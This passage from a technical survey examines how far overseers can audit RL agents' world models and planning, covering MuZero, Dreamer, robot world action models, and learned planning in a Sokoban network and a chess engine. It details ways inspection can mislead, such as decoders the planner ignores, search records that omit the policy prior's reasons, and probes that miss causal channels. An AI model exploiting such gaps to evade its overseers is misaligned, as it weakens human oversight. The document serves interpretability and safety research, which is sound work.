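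An agent's habits can distort its model's predictions even when the model takes every action into account. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that goes into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. Hugging whichever bear appears therefore gives an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. But an experienced agent hugs only teddies, so a model that predicts reward from the sequence of actions, without representing which bear appeared, learns that hugging is worth about 1. If staying at home is worth 0.6, the agent will wrongly prefer the forest, where even the best policy averages 0.5.

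The model has learned what happens when the agent *chooses* to hug, p(reward | hug), but a planner or auditor needs to know what happens if someone *makes* it hug, p(reward | do(hug)). Using the first quantity in place of the second makes dangerous actions look safe, because the agent has taken them only when they were safe. This error shouldn't arise in deterministic games, but it could in a non-deterministic setting such as a building full of people. Rezende and colleagues list MuZero among the models with this weakness. Their remedy is to give the model some of the information that the policy used to choose each action. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a related mistake, in which a sequence model, such as a language model, treats its own actions as evidence about facts it can't observe.

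Even without randomness, an agent can come to rely on its own habits. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a maze where a green or purple signal at the start showed which of two goals would give a reward. The agents learned to take a different path for each colour, so they could infer the signal from their position and no longer had to remember it. When the researchers added a patch of ice that pushed the agents from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. These agents had no world model, but a world model trained on their trips could learn the same shortcut. A probe would then find the correct goal in the model's latent states on every normal trip, and the error would appear only when ice pushed the agent onto the other path.

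#### Robot models that predict success

Recent robot world models often fail when researchers change the actions. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested four released models from two families and found that their predictions changed little with the robot's actions. The models also predicted success for actions that had failed when carried out. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction stated that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a clean video of it lifting the carton. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data dominated by successful attempts.

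*World Models Dream of Success* also reports an attempt to fix the problem. The researchers altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and trained the models on the results. On a physical robot arm, the model predicted something close to success for 33% of failures after this training, compared with 90% after training on successful demonstrations alone. Failures from the robot's normal behaviour helped much less. With the number of failures held equal, the gap between the values of successes and failures was 0.124 with the altered actions and 0.014 with the ordinary failures. Seeing different actions from the same starting point seems to help, and the auditor of the fire door needs this too.

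### Where MuZero's predictions become unreliable

He et al. measured how accurate a MuZero model is for actions the agent would not usually take. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, all in deterministic environments. For any sequence of actions, they compared the total discounted reward the model predicted with the total the environment gave.

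The models were very accurate for the agents' own behaviour over short horizons, but their errors grew as the predictions got longer. Even over the horizon used in training (ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout), the models were not fully value equivalent for the policy that had gathered their data.

He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with more training. They also used saved copies of each model to evaluate the same agent's policy from other stages of training. Each copy was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the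 better policies that came later.

This is a problem for auditors, who mostly want to ask about things the agent doesn't normally do. Any network predicts less well where it has less data, so the result isn't direct evidence that the latent states encode policy. The evaluation by He and colleagues also scored only predicted rewards, so it doesn't show whether the latent states described the environment correctly.

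#### What the policy prior adds

If the model is unreliable for unusual actions, a search that tries many of them should perform poorly. To test this, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's policy prior with a uniform one, so that the search no longer favoured the agent's usual actions. They also removed the value network from the search to isolate what the learned model contributed. With the uniform prior, planning worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With MuZero's own prior and enough simulations, planning beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by far less than it did with a perfect model. It didn't beat the prior in Breakout.

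Besides saving time, the policy prior therefore keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. In Cart Pole, the search's simulated trajectories had smaller errors with the prior than without it. So an auditor who checks only the predictions in ordinary search trees may overestimate the model's accuracy.

He et al. speculate that the model may help MuZero mainly by giving it a more powerful way to represent its policy and values. On this view, the dynamics network serves partly as extra network capacity. Running it forward adds steps of calculation to the policy, and the "predicted states" along the way are intermediate results that needn't describe any future situation. An auditor who decoded them as forecasts would then be misreading them. The gains from planning in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander suggest that the model also does some real predicting, so the speculation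 is unlikely to be a complete explanation.

### Decoding MuZero's predicted states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's latent states directly. They trained MuZero on two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and three Atari games, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They also trained a decoder to turn latent states back into boards or screens. For Atari, they added a loss that pushed each predicted latent state towards the one the encoder produced when the agent reached that point in the game.

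The decoded boards were accurate in familiar positions and stayed accurate for several predicted steps, but they were blurred by twenty steps. The Atari pictures were worse. Small moving objects such as the ball, the paddle and the ghosts blurred or disappeared, especially beyond the five steps used in training. Pictures from early in training, which the finished agent rarely encountered, were also worse.

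One search tree from Gomoku included impossible positions, such as a stone placed on an occupied point, and the decoder turned these into smudged boards. The search also continued past the end of the game, in one case giving White five in a row after Black had already won. The model's value estimate hardly changed and still favoured Black, so it was a better guide to the result there than the decoded board. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the game ended.

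#### How planning can correct model errors

The agents played well despite these errors. One reason Guei and colleagues found is that tree search averages the values of the states it reaches, so estimates that are too high and too low partly cancel out. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 steps gave a much smaller error than using single estimates. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at about 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a narrow range.

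Suppose the robot's model gives three states beyond the north corridor the values 2, 6 and 4, when all three are worth 4. Two of the estimates are wrong, but the average is still 4, so the errors don't affect the robot's choice. An auditor who finds an error in a predicted state therefore can't conclude that it changed the decision. The errors wouldn't cancel out if they were all in the same direction, as they would be for a model that always underestimated crowds.

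Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues think accumulated errors may have outweighed the benefit of searching more.

### Does a decoder make the model easier to audit?

An obvious response is to train every world model to reconstruct what it observes. The vase would then have to appear in the latent state, because a model that merged the two lobbies would reconstruct one of them wrongly. This training seems to do little harm to performance. In Guei and colleagues' experiments, MuZero with a decoder played slightly better at the board games, better at Ms. Pacman, and slightly worse at Breakout and Pong. Chung and colleagues' blue-tile forecasts, described earlier, relied on a similar training loss.

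Reconstruction does make the model's states more legible, but only partly. In Breakout, the decoded picture often lacked the ball, even when the model had predicted no steps ahead, yet the agent played well. The ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction error. The latent state may still have contained the ball's position in a form the decoder didn't use, so an object's absence from the picture is weak evidence that it is missing from the model.

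The opposite mistake is more serious for safety. For example, the robot's latent vector might have two halves. The decoder uses the first, which accurately describes the corridor and the people in it, while the prediction network uses the second, which contains only a rough score for each direction. The auditor then sees an accurate picture of the crowd that the planner never uses. No term in the training loss prevents this, because the decoder and the prediction network can each perform well using different parts of the vector.

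Guei and colleagues' results are compatible with such a split. When they gave the decoder's loss more or less weight, the Breakout pictures became clearer or less clear, but the scores showed no consistent trend. The planner could still have been using pictured information such as the ball's position. To find out, an auditor would have to change the part of the latent state that the decoder reads, so that the picture shows an empty corridor, and check whether the planner's choice changes.

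#### Dreamer-type models

The Dreamer family relies on reconstruction. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) lists the usual parts as an encoder, a dynamics model, a recurrent state that carries information from earlier steps, and a decoder that provides a training signal and helps people interpret the model. According to the review *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), the learned states can still be hard to interpret, and states shaped by reward may lose information that other tasks need.

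Recent robotics work, including *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026), addresses the link between predictions and action, but an auditor first needs to know whether the predictions are right. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) call a model faithful if different environment states have different latent states, and if predicting ahead in the latent space gives the same result as acting in the environment and encoding what follows. They measure the second condition by *latent rollout consistency*, which compares the predicted latent state with the encoded one and is 100% for a faithful model.

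A probe tests only the first condition. In a simulation with perfect state information, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the dynamics. The predictions and the agent's reward got worse, but probes still recovered the state perfectly, so an auditor who relied on probes would have passed the model.

They then tested three kinds of agent on simple tasks: DreamerV3; TD-MPC2, which learns from reward without reconstructing its observations; and LeWM, which learns to predict latent states without using reward. None of the models they studied solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. Probes usually recovered positions well but were less accurate for velocities, particularly when the agent saw only images.

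An agent could score well with an inaccurate world model and poorly with an accurate one. On a task that requires swinging up and balancing a pole, a version of TD-MPC2 given images and the true velocities scored 865, close to the 878 it scored with full state information, but its latent rollout consistency was only 5% after 30 steps. LeWM, working from images, was 97% consistent after ten steps but scored only 151. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 may have learned shortcuts, or that their policy and value networks compensate for errors in the explicit model. LeWM can't compensate this way because it plans with a model learned separately from the task.

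The test episodes came from a random policy, so some of the inaccuracy is probably due to unfamiliar actions, as it was for MuZero. The tasks are also small and deterministic. The researchers present them as counterexamples to the idea that good performance implies an accurate model, and the results don't show how common the problem is.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, found that linear probes could read the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from two image-predicting world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on Breakout. The probes explained 81% to 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position, but less than 60% in its vertical position. Zhang then shifted IRIS's internal states along the directions that the probes had found, and larger shifts changed the model's predictions more. This suggests that IRIS uses the information to predict, but a large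 enough shift in any direction might disturb the predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The experiment also doesn't test whether an agent's actions would change.

#### Joint-embedding models

*Joint-embedding* models, which LeCun favours, predict the latent state of the next observation without reconstructing the observation. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that this leaves an observer with no picture to check.

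*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) argues that a model can predict accurately without recovering the variables that drive the environment, and gives conditions under which it would recover them. Even then, the variables could come in any order and on a distorted scale, so an auditor would still have to work out which one stood for a person. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) adds a training objective that pushes the latent states to match the robot's joint angles and other body measurements. This improved both the probes' accuracy and the robot's performance. It helps an auditor read what the states encode about the robot's own body, but not about the vase, which has no sensor to supply a training target.

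#### Robots that predict the future and barely use it

World action models combine a video model that predicts what a robot will see with a component that produces its movements. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) compared matched designs in which the action component either could or couldn't read the predicted video. Access to the video improved performance by about 15% in unfamiliar conditions and reduced it by 2% to 4% in familiar ones. Because the policies were trained separately, this comparison couldn't establish that the predictions were driving the actions. The study therefore also altered the predicted future inside trained policies, adding noise or reversing its order while keeping everything else fixed.

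Other world action models learn to predict the future during training but don't generate video when they act. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* found that the shared network in such a model holds information about the future that the action component uses only weakly. It proposes adding layers that convert this information into a form the action component can use. Without those layers, an auditor could decode an accurate forecast of a collision from a robot whose movements hardly depended on that forecast.

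## How learned policy and value networks shape or replace explicit planning

An overseer who records every number in a robot's search may still not learn why the robot chose its route. In an agent like MuZero, the search picks the action, but the policy prior steers the search towards some actions, and the value network estimates the future reward beyond the edge of the tree. The record contains both networks' outputs but not the reasons for them.

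### An option the search never tries

At each node, the search follows the action with the highest score, which Schrittwieser and colleagues calculate as

Q(z,a) + c · P(a|z) · √N / (1 + n(a))

- z is the latent state at the node, and a is one of the actions available there.
- Q(z,a) is the average return from the simulations that have tried a at this node, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- P(a|z) is the probability that the policy prior gives to a.
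- n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried a at this node, and N is the total for all its actions.
- c sets the weight of the prior relative to the value.

The term after the plus sign is a bonus for actions with a high prior and few visits. If the search hasn't tried an action, its bonus grows with √N, so a long enough search will try it, though that can take a very long time.

Take a robot that can reach an office by its usual corridor (action A) or by a service lift (action B). The lift is better, with a true value of 0.6 against 0.5 for the corridor. But the lift was out of order for most of the robot's training, so the prior is 0.99 for the corridor and 0.01 for the lift. Let c stay fixed at 1.25, let untried actions have a value of 0, and let every simulation of the corridor return 0.5. The first simulation, when both scores are 0, goes to the corridor. After 100 simulations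 the scores are:

A: 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.99 × √100 / (1 + 100) ≈ 0.62

B: 0 + 1.25 × 0.01 × √100 / (1 + 0) ≈ 0.13

All 100 simulations have gone to the corridor, and the next one will too. The search first tries the lift when the lift's score, 0.0125√N, exceeds the corridor's, 0.5 + 1.2375√N/(1 + N), where N is the number of simulations so far. This takes about 1,790 simulations. A tree of 100 simulations therefore contains none of the lift, the better option, and neither does a tree of 800, the size MuZero used in board games.

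The overseer's record of this search is complete and correct. It shows that the lift had a prior of 0.01 and that the search never visited it. But the record can't show why the prior was so low. The lift was broken in the training data, and the only trace of that is in the policy network's weights.

Even after the search finds the lift, the robot may not use it, because MuZero chooses actions by visit count. Once a simulation has tried the lift and returned 0.6, all later simulations try it too, but the corridor already has many more visits. After 2,000 simulations, the record would show a higher value for the lift but only about 200 visits, against about 1,800 for the corridor, so a robot that takes the most-visited action would still use the corridor. The lift would match the corridor's visit count only after about 3,590 simulations.

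These figures depend heavily on the settings. In MuZero, c rises slowly with N, so the search would first try the lift sooner, after about 1,610 simulations. If untried actions started at 0.5, the value found so far, it would first try the lift after about 99 simulations, and a starting value of 1 would cut that to four. Raising the lift's prior to 0.05 and leaving the starting value at 0 would also give about 99. An overseer has to know these settings before concluding anything from an action's absence from the tree.

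Training can make the neglect worse. The lift received none of the 100 simulations, and the policy prior is trained to match each action's share of simulations, so training on this search would lower the lift's prior further. To counter this, MuZero adds a little random noise to the prior at the root, so the search occasionally tries a neglected action.

A low prior for an action may be justified. It may even result from the policy network computing several moves ahead, as researchers have found the policy network of the chess program Leela can do. In that case, the search record would leave out some of the agent's best reasoning.

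### Futures that the tree leaves out

When a simulation reaches a new node after l steps, the search calculates its return as

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡv

The rewards r₁ to rₗ come from steps that the overseer can find in the tree. The last term is the value network's estimate, v, of the rewards after those steps.

Two different futures can have the same value. With γ = 1 and the rewards used so far, six quiet steps followed by a delivery are worth 10 − 6 = 4. One step through a busy kitchen, with a 10% chance of hitting someone before the delivery, is worth 10 − 1 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If each future begins at a node one step from the fork, the search assigns both branches a return of −1 + 4 = 3. The overseer would see two equally good options, although one is dangerous. If the kitchen route's value were slightly higher, the robot would choose it, and the record would show only that higher value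 as the reason.

The overseer could run the world model from the node, with the policy prior choosing the actions, to see where the robot would probably go. This might well reveal the kitchen. But the value network doesn't run this simulation. It learned its estimate from the results of earlier trips and searches, so the simulated route could look harmless while the estimate reflected something else.

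Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much MuZero depends on deep search trees. Limiting the search to two steps during training still produced reasonably strong policies, even in Sokoban and 9×9 Go. An overseer inspecting a capable agent's tree may therefore see only two moves ahead, with the value network estimating how things go after that.

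The researchers also replaced MuZero's search with one that ignored the policy prior, tried actions in an arbitrary order and picked the one with the highest value. Performance fell sharply. In Sokoban, which has five actions, this search did much worse than the policy prior without search. The same thing happened with a perfect simulator, so errors in the world model were not the cause. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that the value network probably makes larger errors for actions the agent rarely takes. If so, an overseer should be wary of a high value estimate for a rarely chosen option such as the lift, because that estimate may be one of the least reliable in the record.

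### Search during training and search before acting

The same study measured how much MuZero's search contributes at each stage. MuZero uses search to produce training targets, to choose actions while gathering training data, and to choose actions after training. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions that used search for only some of these purposes, on eight tasks that included playing Atari games, controlling simulated bodies, solving Sokoban puzzles and playing Go. They scaled the results so that an untrained policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

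| What the agent used deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (training targets looked one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Search provided most of its benefit during training. In a separate comparison, agents that searched after training did only 7.4 percentage points better than agents that didn't. The gains were strong in just two tasks, 9×9 Go and Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum and balance it.

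Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen a similar split between Go and Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to 100 times more search time than in training. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the agent played well even with a single simulation, where the policy network alone chooses the move. They suggested that this network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

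In a later study, by contrast, He and colleagues found that planning clearly outperformed the policy prior throughout training in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. The two studies had no tasks in common, so their results don't strictly conflict. He and colleagues suggest that the policies in the earlier study may already have been close to optimal, leaving planning little to improve. Their own comparison included agents much earlier in training.

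The value network may also explain part of search's advantage over the raw policy. Search uses it to evaluate nodes and the raw policy doesn't, so a better score with search doesn't have to come from the world model's predictions. This would fit the earlier Breakout result, in which planning without the value network didn't beat the policy prior. The advantage in that game probably came from the value estimates, which are the hardest part of the record to interpret.

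Neither study establishes how often search changes what an agent does. A search that changed one move in a hundred from the one the policy prior ranked highest would barely affect the average score, yet that move might be the one that avoids a collision. An overseer can measure how often this happens directly, because the search tree stores both the prior and the visit counts. If the most-visited action was also the prior's top-ranked action at every step of a trip, a robot that always took the top-ranked action without searching would have made the same moves, given the same observations. Any steps where the two actions differ merit closer inspection.

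### Agents that plan only in training

Hamrick and colleagues had to modify MuZero to get an agent that uses its world model only for training. The Dreamer agents are designed that way. Their predecessor, PlaNet, searched over many possible action sequences before each move, which Google Research's *Introducing Dreamer* describes as requiring a lot of computation.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. Training starts from a recorded situation. The policy network picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and the reward, and the two alternate for 16 imagined steps. A value network estimates the return beyond those steps. Training makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than the value network predicted, and less likely if the return was worse.

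When DreamerV3 acts, only part of its world model runs. An encoder turns each observation into a latent state, a recurrent network adds information from earlier steps, and the policy network uses the result to choose an action. The parts that predict future states and rewards have no effect on that choice. If an engineer found that a Dreamer-style robot's world model failed to predict collisions, and corrected only the parts that make predictions, the robot would drive as before until someone retrained the policy.

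Auditing the world model can still reveal a lot about how the robot's policy was trained. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent practised it only inside its world model. The researchers could decode these practice sessions into video. An auditor who watched a delivery robot's practice sessions might notice that the simulated people always step out of the way. The policy would then have had no practice with people who stand still, which is a good reason to keep the robot away from crowds. The auditor could also check whether the reward model penalises a delivery that injures someone.

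Even a flawless world model wouldn't show that the policy is safe. The policy network may have failed to learn from its training, or it may behave differently in a corridor unlike any it trained in. The auditor can test the policy inside the model, but the result is a forecast that is only as good as the simulation.

Some of the policy's habits may come from imitation rather than from the world model. Dreamer 4 first trains its policy to imitate the actions in recordings. The policy then practises in imagined scenarios, where a penalty discourages it from moving too far from a frozen copy of its earlier, imitating version. If a robot trained this way cuts corners as it drives, it may have copied the human drivers in its data, and an auditor could search the world model's predictions for a reason without finding one.

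Dreamer 4's design addresses one of the problems with auditing MuZero. The policy reads the world model's internal states, but no information flows back, so the current task can influence the predictions only through the actions the agent takes. An auditor can therefore be more confident that a predicted closed door doesn't just reflect what the robot has been told to do. The internal states may still contain information about the policy, though, because Dreamer 4 trains the shared network to predict the recorded actions as well as the video before the imagined practice begins.

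### Robots that imagine before they act

Hamrick and colleagues warn that agents which plan only in training tend to be brittle in unfamiliar situations. They tested whether planning before each action would help, and found that it didn't help much. They trained MuZero on a small set of mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and tested it on mazes of a different kind. Search with the learned model gave very slight gains up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Even with a perfect simulator, the agents stayed well below the level that training directly on the new mazes would have reached.

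Robotics researchers have since returned to the question, using the world action models described earlier. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a model that learns to predict video in training but skips the prediction when it acts, and compared it with versions that predict the future at every decision. In *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with their own implementations and added harder conditions. The first two rows of the table come from *Fast-WAM* and the other three from Li and colleagues. The last column is for versions that generate the video and the actions together.

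| Test | Success without imagined video | Success with imagined video |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin (two-armed tasks) | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| LIBERO (one-armed tasks) | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| RoboCasa, all training data | 76.3% | 78.8% |
| RoboCasa, a tenth of the data | 56.0% | 64.1% |
| LIBERO-Plus (altered scenes) | 60.0% | 70.4% |

Imagining the future helped the robot considerably when data was scarce or the scenes had changed, but made little difference when it had plenty of data and familiar scenes. Learning to predict video mattered even in the easy cases. Without it, success on RoboTwin fell to 83.8%, and a real robot folded a towel successfully only 10% of the time. Li and colleagues had an interest in showing that imagination helps, because they were promoting a design that keeps it, but the comparison of matched designs described earlier found similar results.

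Other studies fit this pattern. *MA-WAM* (2026), which studied teams of agents, found that in eight of nine tasks, planning brought larger relative gains when the training data was of lower quality. In *World Action Planner* (2026), each stage of planning contributed more as the tasks became more complex.

A plan may matter more or less in an emergency than in routine operation, so an overseer can't assume that a measurement from one applies to the other. Similar overall success rates also don't imply similar behaviour on individual tasks. In RoboTwin's uncluttered scenes, the version of the *Fast-WAM* robot that acted without generating video of the future opened a microwave in 62% of trials, while a version that generated video and actions together did so in 3%. The researchers trained the two versions separately, so chance differences in training could explain some of this gap.

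The predictions are also most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar scenes. *GreenWAM* (2026) decoded a robot's predictions of what it would see and compared them with what happened. In randomized scenes, the robot succeeded 85% of the time when its predictions were most accurate and 27% when they were least accurate. Accuracy in the first 100 steps already partly separated successes from failures, so the gap wasn't only because failed attempts are harder to predict. A difficult scene could still cause both bad predictions and bad movements, so the result doesn't prove that the predictions guide the robot's actions.

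#### Choosing between imagined futures

A robot can choose actions more deliberately by generating several candidates, predicting the result of each and picking the best. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested this with a model called Cosmos Policy on simulated kitchen tasks. They saved 48 decision points, generated 16 candidate actions at each, and carried out every candidate to see whether the robot went on to succeed. Picking at random led to success 68.9% of the time. Always picking the best candidate would have raised this to 79.2%.

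The methods tested for choosing among the predictions, including the model's own value estimates and a vision-language model that judged the predicted images, captured little of that gain. In a larger test on 24 tasks, choosing among four candidates by estimated value gave 66.8% success, compared with 65.9% for a single candidate, a difference within the margin of error.

One reason is that the choice of candidate rarely mattered. At 42 of the 48 decision points, either all 16 candidates succeeded or all failed. At the other six, the scoring methods often missed the candidates that would have worked. It is unclear whether the predicted images failed to show the difference or the scoring methods failed to detect it.

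A human overseer reviewing those images might do better than the automatic scores, but would see only the same images. Cosmos Policy decodes only one future moment for each candidate, and a picture of a gripper near a mug may look much the same whether or not the robot is about to drop it. A full video would give the overseer more information.

Generating video is slow, which gives developers a reason to avoid it. One version in the *Fast-WAM* study took 810 milliseconds to generate video of the future and act, compared with 190 milliseconds without the video. Li and colleagues propose a compromise called LAWA, in which the robot predicts a short sequence of compact codes describing the intended changes. LAWA did slightly better than the video-generating version in all three of their simulated tests and responded 42.9% faster. It produces no video when it acts, so an overseer would have to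 work out what the codes mean before inspecting the plan.

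## Planning learned inside networks that are not labelled as planners

An agent like MuZero has one component labelled "planner", but other parts of it may plan too. *Learned internal planning* is the evaluation of future actions by a network that learned to do this in training but was not built as a planner. If the delivery robot's policy network does this, the search tree records only some of the planning behind each turn. A robot with no search might also plan, and an overseer who assumed it only reacted to its surroundings would miss those plans.

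Watching the robot can't show whether it is planning, since either a habit or a plan could send it south. Researchers have therefore looked inside trained networks, mostly ones that play games, where they know what a good plan looks like.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

DRC, one of the agents in Chung and colleagues' forecasting experiment, has no world model and no planner. It is a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. It stores this information in three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the puzzle, and updates them three times before each move. DRC plays Sokoban better than MuZero, and it solves more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move. This suggests planning, though a large enough collection of rules of thumb could have the same effect.

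In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues set out to decide between these explanations. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for evidence of all three.

The researchers guessed that the network stores its plans square by square. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict whether the agent will later step onto it, and from which direction, and whether the agent will push a box off it, and which way. Each question has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The probes used only the network's 32 numbers for that square, so each had just 160 weights. They did far better than probes that received the puzzle itself, so the network must have computed most of the answers already. Giving the probes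 the numbers for neighbouring squares as well barely helped, which suggests that the network keeps each piece of the plan at the square it concerns. When drawn on the board, the probes' answers form trails of arrows from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing.

As the network computes, the trails extend forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several routes growing at once. This resembles a parallel *bidirectional search*, which works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet, whereas MuZero's search only goes forward. In some levels the probes first decoded a direct route that couldn't work, then a longer one that could. When the researchers held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra updates, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later actions. The evidence that DRC *evaluates* its plans is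 the weakest part of the case, because it depends largely on the researchers' reading of individual examples.

To test whether the plans control the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which DRC normally takes, and a long one. They changed the network's activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as part of the plan. They counted a change as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

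| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Send a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random results varied widely between sets of vectors, but the gap was large in nearly every case. The test used handmade levels, 25 designs of each type in eight orientations, and covered only choices between two routes. Even so, it is better evidence that this unlabelled plan governs DRC's behaviour than the forecasting experiment gave for MuZero's recorded plan, because here the researchers changed the plan and the behaviour changed to match.

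The timing also fits, because copies of the agent saved during training began to benefit from extra computing time at about the stage when the probes could read their plans reliably.

### The circuit that builds the plan

A probe may pick up signals that the agent doesn't use. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read DRC's plan without a probe by studying its *channels*. Each of DRC's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so DRC has 96 channels. In a channel for "push right", a high value at a square means that a box there will go right. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and classed 59 as *path channels*, which hold planned movements of the agent or the boxes. Another 16 hold the next action or the positions of objects,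 and the remaining 21 had no pattern the researchers could name.

They then examined the weights that connect the channels, and described how a plan takes shape:

1. The layers that process the image switch on path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. *Plan-extension kernels*, which are small grids of weights, copy this activation to the next square along. Some work forward from boxes and some backward from targets. The kernels for turning corners are weaker, so a path turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
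3. Obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same kernels carry these values back along the path and erase the dead end, which leaves room for another route.
4. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

A delivery robot with such a network would start planning one path from its own position and another from the office door. If the north corridor were blocked, negative values would spread back from the blockage to the fork, and the two paths would join through the south corridor.

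The kernels contain part of a world model, because each one encodes where a box ends up when pushed in a given direction. DRC learned this through model-free training, and a diagram of its design would not show it.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their labels by erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. They also tried to change the agent's next action by editing channels. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box-movement channels and 53.2% of the time with the agent-movement channels. Using the directions that probes had found instead worked 82.5% and 20.7% of the time, respectively. The researchers think the probes had also drawn on channels that only correlate with the plan. An auditor could therefore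 have a probe that predicts an agent's movements well and still have a poor idea of which channels cause them.

The account was accurate enough to guide some changes to the network. DRC had trained only on boards ten squares wide, and its plans broke down over longer distances. When the researchers strengthened the plan-extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a level 40 squares wide.

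This is about as complete an explanation as anyone has given for a learned planner. It covers one network in detail, with a simpler check on four others. DRC's layout makes the analysis easier because every number belongs to a known square. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents learn to plan in general, across environments.

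### Look-ahead inside a chess engine's policy network

Unlike DRC, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which is built along the same lines as AlphaZero, has an explicit tree search that an inspector could mistake for the whole of its planning. As in MuZero, a neural network supplies the search with a policy prior and value estimates, and the search record leaves out any look-ahead inside that network.

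Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without its search. The network alone has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a word. This helps researchers because information about a move tends to stay with the squares the move involves.

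Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and kept the 22,500 or so that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. Such puzzles are more likely to need look-ahead. In one, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. They count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move.

The main technique, *activation patching*, compares the network's run on the puzzle with its run on a slightly altered board, perhaps with a piece missing, where the winning move no longer works. It copies the internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original and measures how much probability the correct first move loses. Copying the square where the *third* move lands had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, the average effect was enough to reduce a probability of 50%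 to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares would have reduced it only to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. A single number, one of roughly 1.5 million like it, controls how much information gets through. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Other parts follow the moves of particular pieces. When the third move was a rook's, for example, the researchers stopped the parts that follow rook moves from using the square where the rook would land. Blocking the matching parts in this way had an effect at least that large in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

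Finally, a probe trained to read off the move two turns ahead was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles itself.

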